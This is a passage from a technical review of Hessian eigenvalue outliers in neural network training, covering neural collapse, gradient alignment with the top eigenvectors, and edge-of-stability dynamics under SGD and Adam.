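Low rank can also arise without weight decay. In their 2026 paper on softmax codes, Garrod and colleagues study a linear head trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation, where the outputs grow without limit. Multiplying low-rank matrices together preserves more of their size. With ten classes and L = 4, if every matrix in the head has the same total size, a rank-2 solution produces outputs about 20 times as large as those of a collapsed solution. Larger outputs make correct predictions more confident, which lowers the loss.

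As the head gets deeper, the best solution in the class they analyse places the K class means evenly around a circle. This is an example of a softmax code, which Jiang and colleagues had earlier found in networks with too few feature dimensions for a simplex frame. A deeper head can therefore have the same effect on the arrangement of class means as a narrow layer.

A circle has only two dimensions, so each layer before the last has at most four outliers, however many classes there are. The last layer can have up to 2(K − 1), because the softmax curvature acts directly on its outputs. In a confident network with ten classes, only the correct class's two neighbours on the circle compete with it. Averaging the curvature over the circle then gives each earlier layer four eigenvalues in the ratio 1 : 0.55 : 0.55 : 0.11. The largest belongs to a step that rotates all the class means towards their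 neighbours, and the smallest to a step that enlarges the circle. The order is reversed in a collapsed network, where a step that raises every correct output has the most curvature and rotations are among the small outliers. The eigenvectors can therefore distinguish the two states even when noise makes the outliers hard to count.

The same paper explains why wide networks often avoid this outcome. Early in training, larger singular values of the output matrix grow faster than smaller ones, which amplifies any initial differences. In a very wide network with random weights, the first updates are almost perfectly aligned with a simplex frame, so there is little difference to amplify. Garrod and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with ReLU heads of different sizes. The effective rank of the outputs fell as the head got deeper and generally rose as it got wider. With a one-layer head, the effective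 rank was about K − 1, as in neural collapse.

### Residual networks and transformers

Depth has the opposite effect in some common architectures. Súkeník and colleagues proved in 2025 that the best ResNets and transformers come closer to collapse as they get deeper, with either squared loss or cross-entropy. In their experiments on image and text datasets, collapse also became more prominent with depth.

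Residual connections could plausibly explain the difference. A plain layer needs nonzero weights for every dimension it passes on, so each dimension adds to the penalty. A residual block can pass on all of them with zero weights, which add nothing to the penalty. Garrod and colleagues likewise suspect that these connections help explain why collapse is so common. They point out that most of the networks in the original 2020 study of collapse had residual connections, and that VGG, which lacks them, collapsed least.

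Approximate collapse in a residual network supports the upper limit of K(K − 1) outliers under cross-entropy, apart from small eigenvalues due to the remaining scatter. It does not imply that the outliers are equal in size. The features inside a block are a transformed copy of those that enter it, so they merge when the incoming features merge, but their means need not form an orthogonal or simplex frame. The balance between layers that made all the eigenvalues equal in the linear head also fails when signals can bypass a layer.

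### Classes of unequal size

Papyan's analysis and Garrod and Keating's Hessian theorems cover only classes of equal size. Garrod and Keating consider unequal classes only to show that the corresponding form of collapse is also not the best solution in a deep linear head under cross-entropy.

Their squared-loss model can be extended to predict a spectrum. Let class k have n_k examples, let N be the total, and suppose that the class means stay orthogonal. The loss then separates into one problem per class. With weak regularisation, the eigenvalue of layer l that belongs to output c and the examples of class k is approximately

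```
n_c^((L−l)/(L+1)) × n_k^(l/(L+1)) / N
```

If nine of ten classes have 5,000 examples each and the tenth has 50, the third layer of a four-layer head still has 100 outliers, but their heights differ. The 81 that involve only the common classes are the highest. If their height is 1, the nine for the rare class's output on common examples have height 0.40, the nine for common outputs on the rare class's examples have height 0.06, and the one that involves the rare class twice has height 0.025. The ten smallest might disappear into a noisy bulk.

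Stronger regularisation reduces the number of outliers. In this example, the rare class drops out of the solution at about one-fortieth of the regularisation strength that removes the common classes. The network then outputs zero for examples of that class, and the 19 outliers that involve it vanish, leaving 81. Someone counting the outliers could then infer that the dataset has nine classes when it has ten.

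### More classes than feature dimensions

A layer with fewer than K² weights cannot have K² outliers. The language model of Meterez and colleagues has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 1,024 feature dimensions, so K² is about 67 million, but the unembedding layer has only 8.4 million weights. Under cross-entropy, up to (K − 1) × 1,024 of that layer's eigenvalues can be nonzero, which is all but 1,024 of them.

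This layer therefore has almost no exactly flat directions like those that surround the outliers in the collapsed model, even if the features for each token merge completely. Any separation between the outliers and the bulk must come from differences in the size of the eigenvalues. A softmax code is one arrangement of the class means for this case, but it does not by itself determine the number of large eigenvalues. That number also depends on which tokens compete for probability and how often each occurs.

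An explanation based on collapse also has difficulty with the rest of the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvalues below the part they link to the vocabulary follow the same power law at all three batch sizes tested, with or without Adam's rescaling. In the collapsed head, all eigenvalues below the outliers are zero, so the model does not account for this tail.

### Random-matrix models

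Papyan describes an influential 2017 model in which Pennington and Bahri split the Hessian into G and E. They assumed that the eigenvalues of G follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and those of E follow the semicircle law, both standard distributions in random matrix theory. This gives a continuous bulk and allows for negative eigenvalues. But both distributions end at a sharp edge, so the model has no separate outliers. Papyan's measurements of E also rule out the semicircle.

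Later models include outliers. Granziol and colleagues assumed a semicircle bulk with several outliers, but did not explain why the outliers appear. Garrod and Keating acknowledge that Liao and Mahoney's 2021 analysis of nonlinear models produces outliers, but object that it gives a general number of them rather than the K or K² seen in classification networks. Arjevani adds that such models usually describe the limit of large dimensions, whereas the pattern already exists in very small networks.

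*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* shows where random-matrix theory can do better than a theory of the end of training. In its theoretical model, outliers appear before the network learns harder features. They leave the lower edge of the bulk at a threshold that one can calculate, and their eigenvectors align with those features. These outliers come from the structure of the task, not from merged classes. Random-matrix theory can also be combined with class means, by using the means to find the special directions and the theory to calculate how much scatter makes them undetectable.

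### The decoupling conjecture

The decoupling conjecture that Wu and colleagues proposed in *Dissecting Hessian* also explains how outliers can arise without collapse. The product of the two separately averaged factors has an outlier for each pairing of a large eigenvalue of the output factor with a large eigenvalue of the feature factor. After a ReLU, the common mean of the features can give the feature factor a single dominant eigenvalue. This eigenvalue, combined with the K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues of the output factor, can produce K − 1 outliers without clustering by class, as in the unembedding layer of a language model.

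This explanation applies from the start of training, when neural collapse cannot yet explain the outliers. In a collapsed network, however, it predicts no difference in size between the small outliers and the large ones.

For ten classes, there would be nine outliers if a common mean produces them and ten if collapse under cross-entropy does, so counting them barely distinguishes the two explanations. Their eigenvectors differ more clearly. Each eigenvector of a layer's Hessian has one entry per weight, so we can write it as a matrix and see which feature directions it uses. If a common mean produces the outliers, the K − 1 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues all use the same feature direction. If collapse produces them, the top K eigenvectors together use K − 1 directions, which is nine for ten classes.

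### Separating the accounts by experiment

The most informative experiment would change the arrangement of the class means while keeping the number of classes, the data and the loss the same. Garrod and Keating's two-layer model shows that this is possible, since it has both collapsed and paired runs. The same could be done with ResNet-20 and a linear head under cross-entropy, at a width and weight decay where both outcomes occur. One would train with many random seeds, group the runs by the rank of their outputs, and compare the number of Hessian outliers in a middle layer of the head between groups, using runs with similar training loss.

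| What determines the outliers | Collapsed runs | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes alone | same count as paired runs | same count as collapsed runs |
| Common feature mean, averaged separately | 9, sharing one feature direction | up to 5, sharing one feature direction |
| Class means, arranged as each solution predicts | 81 in three groups | 25 in two groups |

A second intervention would test whether the outliers depend on features merging within each class. One could add a penalty that keeps the features within each class spread out in directions the last layer ignores, like the third feature in the two-class example. If class means are enough to produce the outliers, the outliers should remain until the scatter approaches the threshold, while the bulk eigenvalues grow toward them. If the outliers vanished at a much lower level of scatter, collapse would matter more than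 the algebra suggests.

Both experiments should also measure the Hessian of the whole network, because the proof for full networks requires unrealistically deep heads. If collapse in the head explains the spectra that Sagun and Papyan measured, changing the head's solution would also change the outliers of the full Hessian. If the number of outliers in the full Hessian stayed the same while the number in the middle layer fell from 81 to 25, the full Hessian's outliers would have to come mainly from other layers.

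## Why gradients line up with the outlier directions

For several years the outlier directions looked like the place where learning happens. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, reported that early in training the gradient of the loss comes to lie almost entirely among them. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. For the measurement itself they used the whole training set. They computed the gradient g and the Hessian, projected g onto the eigenvectors of the K largest eigenvalues, and recorded the share

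```
f = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²
```

They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, f started low and soon rose close to 1. The MNIST network has about 90,000 parameters, so a random direction would have an f of about 0.0001. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors accounted for 20 per cent of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten accounted for 93 per cent and the next ten for 1 per cent.

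For a wider range of settings, they used a proxy that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between g and Hess g. If the bulk eigenvalues were zero, this cosine could not exceed √f, so its square would be a lower bound on f. The cosine was 0.96 for several MNIST networks, so f would be at least 0.92. It was 0.89 for a network trained with Adam and 0.86 for networks trained on shuffled labels, which give bounds of 0.79 and 0.74. A regression task without classes gave a cosine of 0.99, so the alignment, like the outliers, is not specific to classification.

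The space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors also changed little after about 100 steps, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten kept changing. According to *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026), when the step size is very small, the top space moves slowly if the bulk eigenvalues of the full Hessian and of each class's Hessian are small.

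Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that learning might need only K slowly changing directions. To first order, a step −ηg with learning rate η lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If g lies almost entirely in the top space, a step along g_top alone should lower the loss by nearly as much. They did not test this, and warned that updates restricted to these directions could change the spectrum itself.

### A steep direction and a flat one

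The flaw in the argument shows up with only two parameters. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, use the loss

```
ℒ(x, y) = ½ (1000 x² + y²)
```

which has curvature 1000 along x and 1 along y. At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), so f is 0.9975. Yet the steep direction accounts for only 0.05 of the loss and the flat one for 0.125. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the squared gradient is 2λ times the loss that remains there. The gradient therefore exaggerates the steep direction a thousandfold relative to the flat one.

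Full-batch gradient descent would soon end the alignment. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999. Starting from (1, 1), the two gradient components are equal after about 66 steps, and after 100 steps f is below 0.001. To imitate random batches, Song and colleagues add either 100xy or −100xy to the loss at each step, chosen at random. The updates become

```
x  →  0.9 x     ∓  0.01 y
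y  →  0.9999 y  ∓  0.01 x
```

The noise now keeps x from settling at zero. At its typical distance from zero, 0.023y, the steep part of the gradient is 23 times as large as the flat part, and f is about 0.998. All the lasting progress is in y, which takes 10,000 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7.

The first-order argument fails here because it ignores the loss added by noise. To first order, the steep part of the gradient lowers the loss by an average of 0.0526y² per step, over 500 times the 0.0001y² from the flat part. But curvature reduces the steep part's decrease by 0.0026y², and noise in x raises the loss by the other 0.05y², so the steep part only undoes the noise from previous steps.

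### Restricting the updates

To test the conclusion on networks, Song and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small transformer on 1,000 film-review sentences, using squared loss and batches of 50. Once the alignment was high (a smoothed √f above 0.95), they switched to one of two modified optimisers. Dom-SGD projects every update onto the space spanned by the top K eigenvectors, and Bulk-SGD removes that projection from every update. They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step so that the projections were never out of date.

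With Dom-SGD the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly, while with Bulk-SGD it fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, even though the projection discards most of each update. The switch came at a training accuracy of 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer, so the effect is not limited to the end of training. Dom-SGD also failed to reduce the loss with cross-entropy, and on a VGG11 and a ResNet8.

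They explain the alignment as in the quadratic, with noise pushing the weights up the walls of a narrow valley whose floor slopes gently downhill. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, f fell almost at once to near zero, and it rose again as soon as they switched back. Smaller batches increased the alignment, and so did adding artificial noise to full-batch training. The weights followed nearly the same path with and without the noise, even though the direction of the gradient changed completely, which is strong evidence for this explanation. Full-batch training also shows alignment at large learning rates, but there it comes from oscillation at the limit of stability.

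None of this rules out training in a small number of dimensions. Song and colleagues point out that others trained a ResNet8 in 15 dimensions without losing accuracy, but those dimensions came from the path of earlier training. In the quadratic, the training path runs mainly along y, while the top eigenvector points along x.

Later experiments mostly gave similar results. *BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of the update separately after 4,000 steps. The speed of convergence depended strongly on the size of the flat part and barely on the size of the steep part. On CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, *DOME* removed the dominant directions of the gradient covariance, which span a closely related space, and the training loss ended up slightly lower. In those runs, the gradient's share in that space shrank as the loss fell, so the share does not always stay near 1 throughout training.

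Song and colleagues switched only after the gradient had aligned, so their experiments don't show whether steep directions matter at the very start. They do matter in the quadratic, where the first few dozen steps from (1, 1) remove 99.9 per cent of the loss, nearly all of it along x. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) ran Bulk-SGD from the first step. Bulk-SGD was often at least as accurate as SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. One possible reason is that Bulk-SGD raised the sharpness faster than SGD did in Song and colleagues' measurements, while Dom-SGD lowered it. Steep updates may therefore keep training stable while adding little to learning.

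### Step size, momentum and Adam

How large a step can be before noise outweighs its benefit depends on the direction. For a quadratic loss, let cᵢ be the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i, and κᵢ² the variance of the gradient noise along it. An update restricted to a set of eigenvectors lowers the expected loss only if

```
η  <  2 Σ λᵢ² cᵢ²  /  Σ λᵢ (λᵢ² cᵢ² + κᵢ²)
```

where the sums run over that set. In the two-parameter example, once x has settled into its typical range, the limit is 0.0001 for the steep direction and 0.32 for the flat one. The first number equals the learning rate, which is why steep updates make no headway on average.

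In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove that high-dimensional quadratics have a range of step sizes where updates along steep directions raise the loss and updates along flat directions lower it. The range exists at almost any level of alignment if the gap between outliers and bulk is large enough. They also prove that when alignment is very high, it tends to fall whatever the step size. Their theorems assume that the steep directions remain a fixed fraction of all dimensions as the dimension grows. This assumption doesn't fit a network with ten outliers among millions of parameters, so the theorems support the mechanism better than they predict its size in a real network.

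Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update, should help in such a valley. Steep components that keep changing sign cancel in the sum, and flat components accumulate. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to ten times its single-step size. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient, meaning the rate at which plain gradient descent would make the same progress along that part. These are their averages for the transformer over the first 1,000 full-batch steps:

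| Method | Top K directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.467 |
| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.66 |

Momentum multiplied the rate in the flat directions by about eight, close to the expected ten. The value of 0.0004 for Adam is indistinguishable from zero, because its standard deviation is 0.01. Adam's base learning rate also differs from gradient descent's, so it is easier to compare the two columns within a row than to compare rows. Across these methods, the loss fell faster when the rate in the flat directions was higher.

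### Weights that align with the outliers

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) prove a different kind of alignment, of the weights instead of the gradient, in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*. In their first setting, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and SGD trains a one-layer classifier with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, using each example once. After a number of steps inversely proportional to the learning rate, the weight vector for each class lies almost entirely in the span of the top K eigenvectors of its own Hessian block. The part outside this span shrinks with the variance of the noise in each coordinate.

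Gradients line up with the Hessian's outlier directions because both come from the class means. The gradient, averaged over the examples, pushes the weights along those means, and weight decay erases the random starting weights in every other direction. The Hessian's outliers point along the same means. This alignment doesn't require collapsed inputs. In one illustration with ten classes and 1,000 dimensions, it occurs even though a typical example lies ten times as far from its class mean as the mean lies from the origin.

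The second setting has two classes of two clouds each, arranged so that no straight line separates the classes, which is why the network needs a hidden layer. The last layer's Hessian block starts with a single outlier, which comes from the positive mean of the ReLU features, and acquires four during training. Fewer appear if SGD gets stuck at a classifier that recognises only some of the clouds. The number of outliers therefore depends on how many clouds the network distinguishes, not on the number of labels.

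Gur-Ari and colleagues found the opposite when they relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even. Only two large eigenvalues remained, although the images still formed ten groups. A plausible explanation is that their network gave all odd digits similar features, as neural collapse would predict, while the clouds in the theoretical model keep separate features.

*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) extends the analysis of the one-layer classifier beyond the path of SGD. If the noise is weak enough, at least one outlier exists at every point in parameter space, so an outlier alone does not show that the classifier has learned.

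In the one-layer classifier, directions away from the class means have almost no curvature and almost no systematic slope, so even noiseless gradient descent aligns with the outliers. Gur-Ari and colleagues had solved a similar model with two classes and no input noise, where every direction outside the top space is exactly flat. In Song and colleagues' networks, by contrast, the bulk still had a useful slope, and the noiseless gradients pointed there.

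### The gradient at a collapsed optimum

Garrod and Keating connect the gradient to neural collapse through the linear head with squared loss. As in Papyan's formula for the weights, the loss gradient g̃ for one layer exactly balances weight decay at an optimum. With λ for the decay coefficient,

```
g̃ = −λ W
```

Flattening the collapsed weight matrix gives their theorem, in which s is again its singular value, and v_c and u_c are the directions of the mean of class c before and after the layer:

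```
g̃ = −λ s × ( u₁ ⊗ v₁ + … + u_K ⊗ v_K )
```

The loss gradient is a linear combination of only K of the K² outlier eigenvectors, those in which the output class and the input class match. The others don't contribute because the only remaining error is that every correct output falls slightly short of 1. With four classes and the settings of the earlier worked example, each matching pair has a coefficient of −0.00007 and the other 12 have coefficients of zero.

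The theorem describes the optimum, where the loss gradient and weight decay cancel and gradient descent stops moving, rather than the training that leads there. The identity g̃ = −λW also holds at every stationary point of any network with weight decay, whether or not the network has collapsed. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained without regularisation by default and saw the alignment within 50 steps, so neither this balance nor neural collapse played a part in their measurement.

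The identity connects the theorem to the work of Ben Arous and colleagues. Once training with weight decay settles, the average loss gradient points exactly opposite to the weights, so if the weights lie among the outlier directions, the loss gradient does too.

The linear head also rules out the kind of learning that Song and colleagues observed. Its loss gradient is an average of terms Aᵀr ⊗ h, where r is the error, and its Hessian is AᵀA ⊗ (average of hhᵀ). The slope is therefore zero in any direction where this Hessian has zero curvature. At collapse, only K² directions have nonzero curvature, so the loss gradient must lie in the span of the outlier directions. A real network has many small but nonzero eigenvalues in its bulk, so its gradient can also have a component there, which is impossible in the collapsed model.

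### Which K directions?

Under squared loss, the K² outlier eigenvalues of the collapsed layer are all equal, so g̃ is an eigenvector. Depending on the choice of eigenbasis, the loss gradient can lie along a single eigenvector or have a component along each of the K². The number K comes from describing the eigenvectors by pairs of class means.

The theorem also does not imply that f is close to 1. In the state it describes, K² eigenvalues are tied, so the "top K" eigenvectors are not defined. If rounding errors picked K directions at random from the tied space, these directions would contain on average 1/K of the squared gradient, or 10 per cent for ten classes. Song and colleagues' squared-loss networks were not close to this state. Their K largest eigenvalues were far above the next K, so their top space was well defined.

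Garrod and Keating tested the theorem by measuring how g̃ divides among the pairs of class means. In the linear model, the shares matched the prediction to five significant figures. With ResNet-20 on MNIST, each of the ten matching pairs eventually accounted for about 0.1 of the squared length, and the mismatched pairs for almost none. A version with ReLU layers and ordinary weight decay gave the same result with more noise. At convergence, this test is equivalent to checking the form of the weight matrix, because g̃ = −λW. The rise of the matching shares early in training is more informative because the two forces do not yet balance, but the theorem doesn't cover that stage.

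Cross-entropy removes the ambiguity. Let f_c again be the label of class c with its mean subtracted. Apart from a rotation that the weights and the Hessian share, the collapsed weight matrix is proportional to f₁f₁ᵀ + … + f_K f_Kᵀ. Flattened, it points along

```
w = f₁ ⊗ f₁ + … + f_K ⊗ f_K
```

This is the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue in the cross-entropy theorem. That eigenvalue occurs only once, so the loss gradient at the optimum lies along a single top eigenvector. A step opposite to the gradient raises every correct output relative to the others, which always lowers the cross-entropy but also always raises the weight-decay penalty.

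This prediction is more specific than the one for squared loss, but with ten classes the top eigenvalue is only 11 per cent larger than each of the next nine. Small differences between classes could therefore mix those ten eigenvectors and spread the gradient over them. The gradient would still lie in the span of the top K eigenvectors, because the remaining outliers are about a tenth as large. In the early cross-entropy runs of Gur-Ari and colleagues, the gradient was spread over all ten top eigenvectors, apparently without concentrating on any of them.

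Testing the collapsed model would require training a network with cross-entropy and weight decay until it is close to convergence, using full batches and a learning rate low enough to avoid oscillation. If the collapsed model is right, the loss gradient should then line up with the top eigenvector even without noise. Song and colleagues found that noiseless gradients pointed into the bulk, but their networks were still learning.

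## What sets the largest eigenvalue during training

The test proposed above needs a learning rate low enough to avoid oscillation. How low depends on the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For much of training, the learning rate also limits how sharp the loss can become, so it often affects the size of the largest outliers more than the number of classes does.

### The stability limit

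Take a loss with one parameter, ½ax², where a is the curvature. Its gradient is ax, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

```
x  →  x − ηax  =  (1 − ηa) x
```

With a = 20 and a start at x = 1, four learning rates lead to very different results:

| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − ηa | Distance from the minimum after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
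| 0.10 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 6.2 |

On a one-parameter quadratic with curvature a > 0, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηa|, so the distance shrinks only if a < 2/η. On a quadratic with many parameters, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-parameter problem whose curvature is the eigenvalue, so gradient descent diverges if the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η.

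Momentum changes the limit, and *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the two common versions. With the usual decay factor of 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η for standard momentum and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's variant.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In neural networks, the sharpness changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. With a very small learning rate and squared loss, the sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. They call this progressive sharpening.

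At a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, a little farther each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The loss then kept falling, with many small reversals, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. On a quadratic, training would have diverged. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

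The limit can keep the sharpness far below the level it would otherwise reach. In an approximation of training with infinitely small steps, the sharpness of a VGG with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to stay stable throughout. It can also train the network in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5. That limit is almost 180 times lower than the peak, even though the data, architecture and number of classes are the same.

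Why the sharpness rises is less clear. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises more in narrow networks than in wide ones, and more with greater depth or more training data. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) lists the amount of data, depth and batch size as the key factors, and leaves out width because the evidence on it conflicts. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves, for one small classifier and suitable starting points, that the sharpness rises at every step until it passes 2/η. In that proof, the outputs move closer to the decision boundary, where the loss function itself curves more. Cohen and colleagues instead traced the rise in their networks to growth in the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The theorem therefore shows that sharpening can happen, but it probably doesn't explain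 the usual case.

### Why training does not diverge

The network with two weights from the first section shows what stops the divergence. Its loss is ½(ab − 1)², every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the sharpness there is a² + b². A little algebra gives the effect of one gradient step on the imbalance between the weights:

```
a² − b²  →  (a² − b²) × (1 − η²(ab − 1)²)
```

With very small steps the imbalance stays constant. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.6, training would then end at a minimum with sharpness 4.15. Now let η = 0.5, so that the limit is 4. The output ab swings around its target of 1:

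```
1.20,  0.78,  1.23,  0.75,  1.24,  0.75,  1.23,  0.77,  1.20,  0.81,  1.16, …
```

At first the swings get larger because the nearby minima are too sharp. But each swing, in either direction, makes the error nonzero, which reduces the imbalance. After four steps, the nearest minima have a sharpness just under 4. The swings soon begin to shrink, and training settles at a minimum with a sharpness of about 3.7.

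Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the same correction works for a large class of loss functions. Let x be the distance from the valley floor along the top eigenvector, and let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a quadratic approximation the sharpness is constant, so nothing could ever bring y down. The third-order term of the Taylor expansion adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the loss gradient. A gradient step moves against that vector, so it lowers the sharpness whichever side of the valley x is on. The result is a pair of simple equations:

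```
x  →  −(1 + ηy) x
y  →  y + η (rise − ½ brake × x²)
```

Here "rise" is the rate of progressive sharpening and "brake" is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. If rise is 2 and brake is 400, the sharpness grows until the oscillation reaches a size of 0.1, then falls. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, progressive sharpening takes over again and the cycle repeats. Training continues in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that the path stays close to that of a constrained problem, which is to lower the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η.

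The theory assumes progressive sharpening and does not explain it. It does explain why sharpness grew faster under Bulk-SGD than under ordinary SGD in the experiments on restricted updates. Bulk-SGD removes the part of each step that lies along the steep directions, and in the theory, movement along those directions limits the growth of sharpness.

### One outlier at the limit or several

Damian and colleagues assume that only one eigenvalue is at the limit and that the next is clearly below it. Real networks don't always satisfy this assumption. Cohen and colleagues also followed the next few eigenvalues and found that each rose until it levelled off near 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) note that the motion becomes more complex when several eigenvalues are unstable. They therefore average out the oscillations and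 derive an equation for the smoothed path, which accurately predicts the loss curves of several practical networks.

The limit thus caps the upper part of the spectrum. Suppose a network's largest eigenvalues would be 2,000, 500, 300 and 100 if training used tiny steps. With a limit of 200, the first three could all end up near 200 and the fourth might be unaffected. The outliers would then be much more equal than the class structure alone implies, and the ratio ζ of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th would be smaller. So roughly equal outliers in a network at the edge of stability are poor evidence for the equal eigenvalues of the squared-loss collapse theorem. One would have to repeat the measurement at a lower learning rate to check whether the limit had made them equal.

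The ceiling affects only how large the outliers can become. It doesn't explain why there are about K of them, or why they point along class means.

### Small batches

With random batches, a direction can be unstable even if its average curvature is below 2/η, because some batches have much more curvature than others. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, use a stability condition from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. When the batch size B is small compared with the dataset, it is approximately

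```
(1 − ηλ₁)²  +  η² s² / B  ≤  1
```

where λ₁ is the sharpness and s² is the variance, across examples, of the curvature along the top eigenvector. If s is c times λ₁, this simplifies to

```
λ₁  ≤  (2/η) / (1 + c²/B)
```

Class structure makes c large. In the collapsed squared-loss head, a step along one of the outlier eigenvectors u_c ⊗ v_k changes the output only for examples of class k. All the curvature in that direction therefore comes from one class in K, so c² = K − 1. With ten classes, the ceiling falls to 93 per cent of 2/η for batches of 128 and to 47 per cent for batches of eight. With 1,000 classes and batches of 128, it falls to 11 per cent. In a real network the reduction is at least this large, because examples of the same class also differ from one another.

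Jastrzębski and colleagues predicted that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch would lower the highest sharpness reached during training, and they found both effects in a small convolutional network and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. In the small network, the maximum was 26.27 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 at 0.01, surprisingly close to the full-batch limits of 20 and 200. Both maxima are slightly above the limits, possibly because the measurement used a small part of the training set, and the top eigenvalue of a subset is on average larger than that of the whole set.

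The sharpness peaked early, at around 60 per cent training accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the spectra at the peaks for two learning rates and saw more outliers at the lower rate. Anyone counting outliers should therefore report the learning rate along with the number of classes.

Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually does not settle at a fixed level. Cohen and colleagues found that large batches reproduce the full-batch behaviour and that smaller batches keep the sharpness lower. With cross-entropy loss and a batch size of eight, the sharpness fell during most of training, starting when accuracy was only 66 per cent. They also caution that nobody had shown that the stability condition above holds exactly throughout SGD training.

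In SGD, a different measure of curvature seems to replace the sharpness as the quantity that levels off at 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found this behaviour in "batch sharpness", the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) builds on their work to explain why the full-batch sharpness stays lower. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds a similar regime for SGD with momentum, but the limit depends on the batch size. It tests for this regime by suddenly changing the training settings partway through. If the network is near its limit, a destabilising change makes the loss spike, but a stabilising change does not.

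But noise doesn't always favour low curvature. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), random label errors cause progressive sharpening if they are much stronger in some outputs than in others, and the same happened in a small transformer.

### Adaptive methods

Adam rescales each parameter's update, so its stability limit applies to the Hessian after the same rescaling. With the usual momentum setting, the limit is 38/η, ten times the limit for gradient descent with standard momentum, because Adam averages past gradients whereas standard momentum adds them up.

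This leaves the unscaled Hessian, in which Papyan counted outliers, without a fixed ceiling. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that one can still describe its largest eigenvalue by adding a correction that depends on how the optimiser filters past gradients. In their work on smoothed paths, Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that the oscillations of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, adjust the step sizes to the local curvature and also steer the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where larger steps are possible. An outlier may therefore be lower under an adaptive method because training has moved to a region of lower curvature, and not only because the rescaling hides it.

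### The end of training under squared loss

Under squared loss, the collapse theory predicts a fixed final value for the outlier eigenvalues. With ten classes, a four-layer head, 5,000 examples per class and weak regularisation, Garrod and Keating's theorems give a value of about 0.018 in each layer and 0.073 for the whole head. The collapsed head would be unstable only at a learning rate above about 27, so at any ordinary learning rate it is far from the edge of stability.

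In Cohen and colleagues' squared-loss networks, the largest Hessian eigenvalue also settles at a fixed value, 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01 this is 200, about 2,700 times the value predicted for the collapsed head. Differences in how the two papers scale the loss are much too small to explain the gap.

The two results are compatible because one describes the last layers at a regularised optimum and the other describes a whole network that has just learned its training images. But they cannot both describe the same network at the same time. If a network at the edge of stability later reached neural collapse, and its earlier layers behaved like its last ones, its sharpness would have to fall by orders of magnitude in between. Tracking the full Hessian through a very long training run with squared loss and weight decay would show whether that happens.

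### The end of training under cross-entropy

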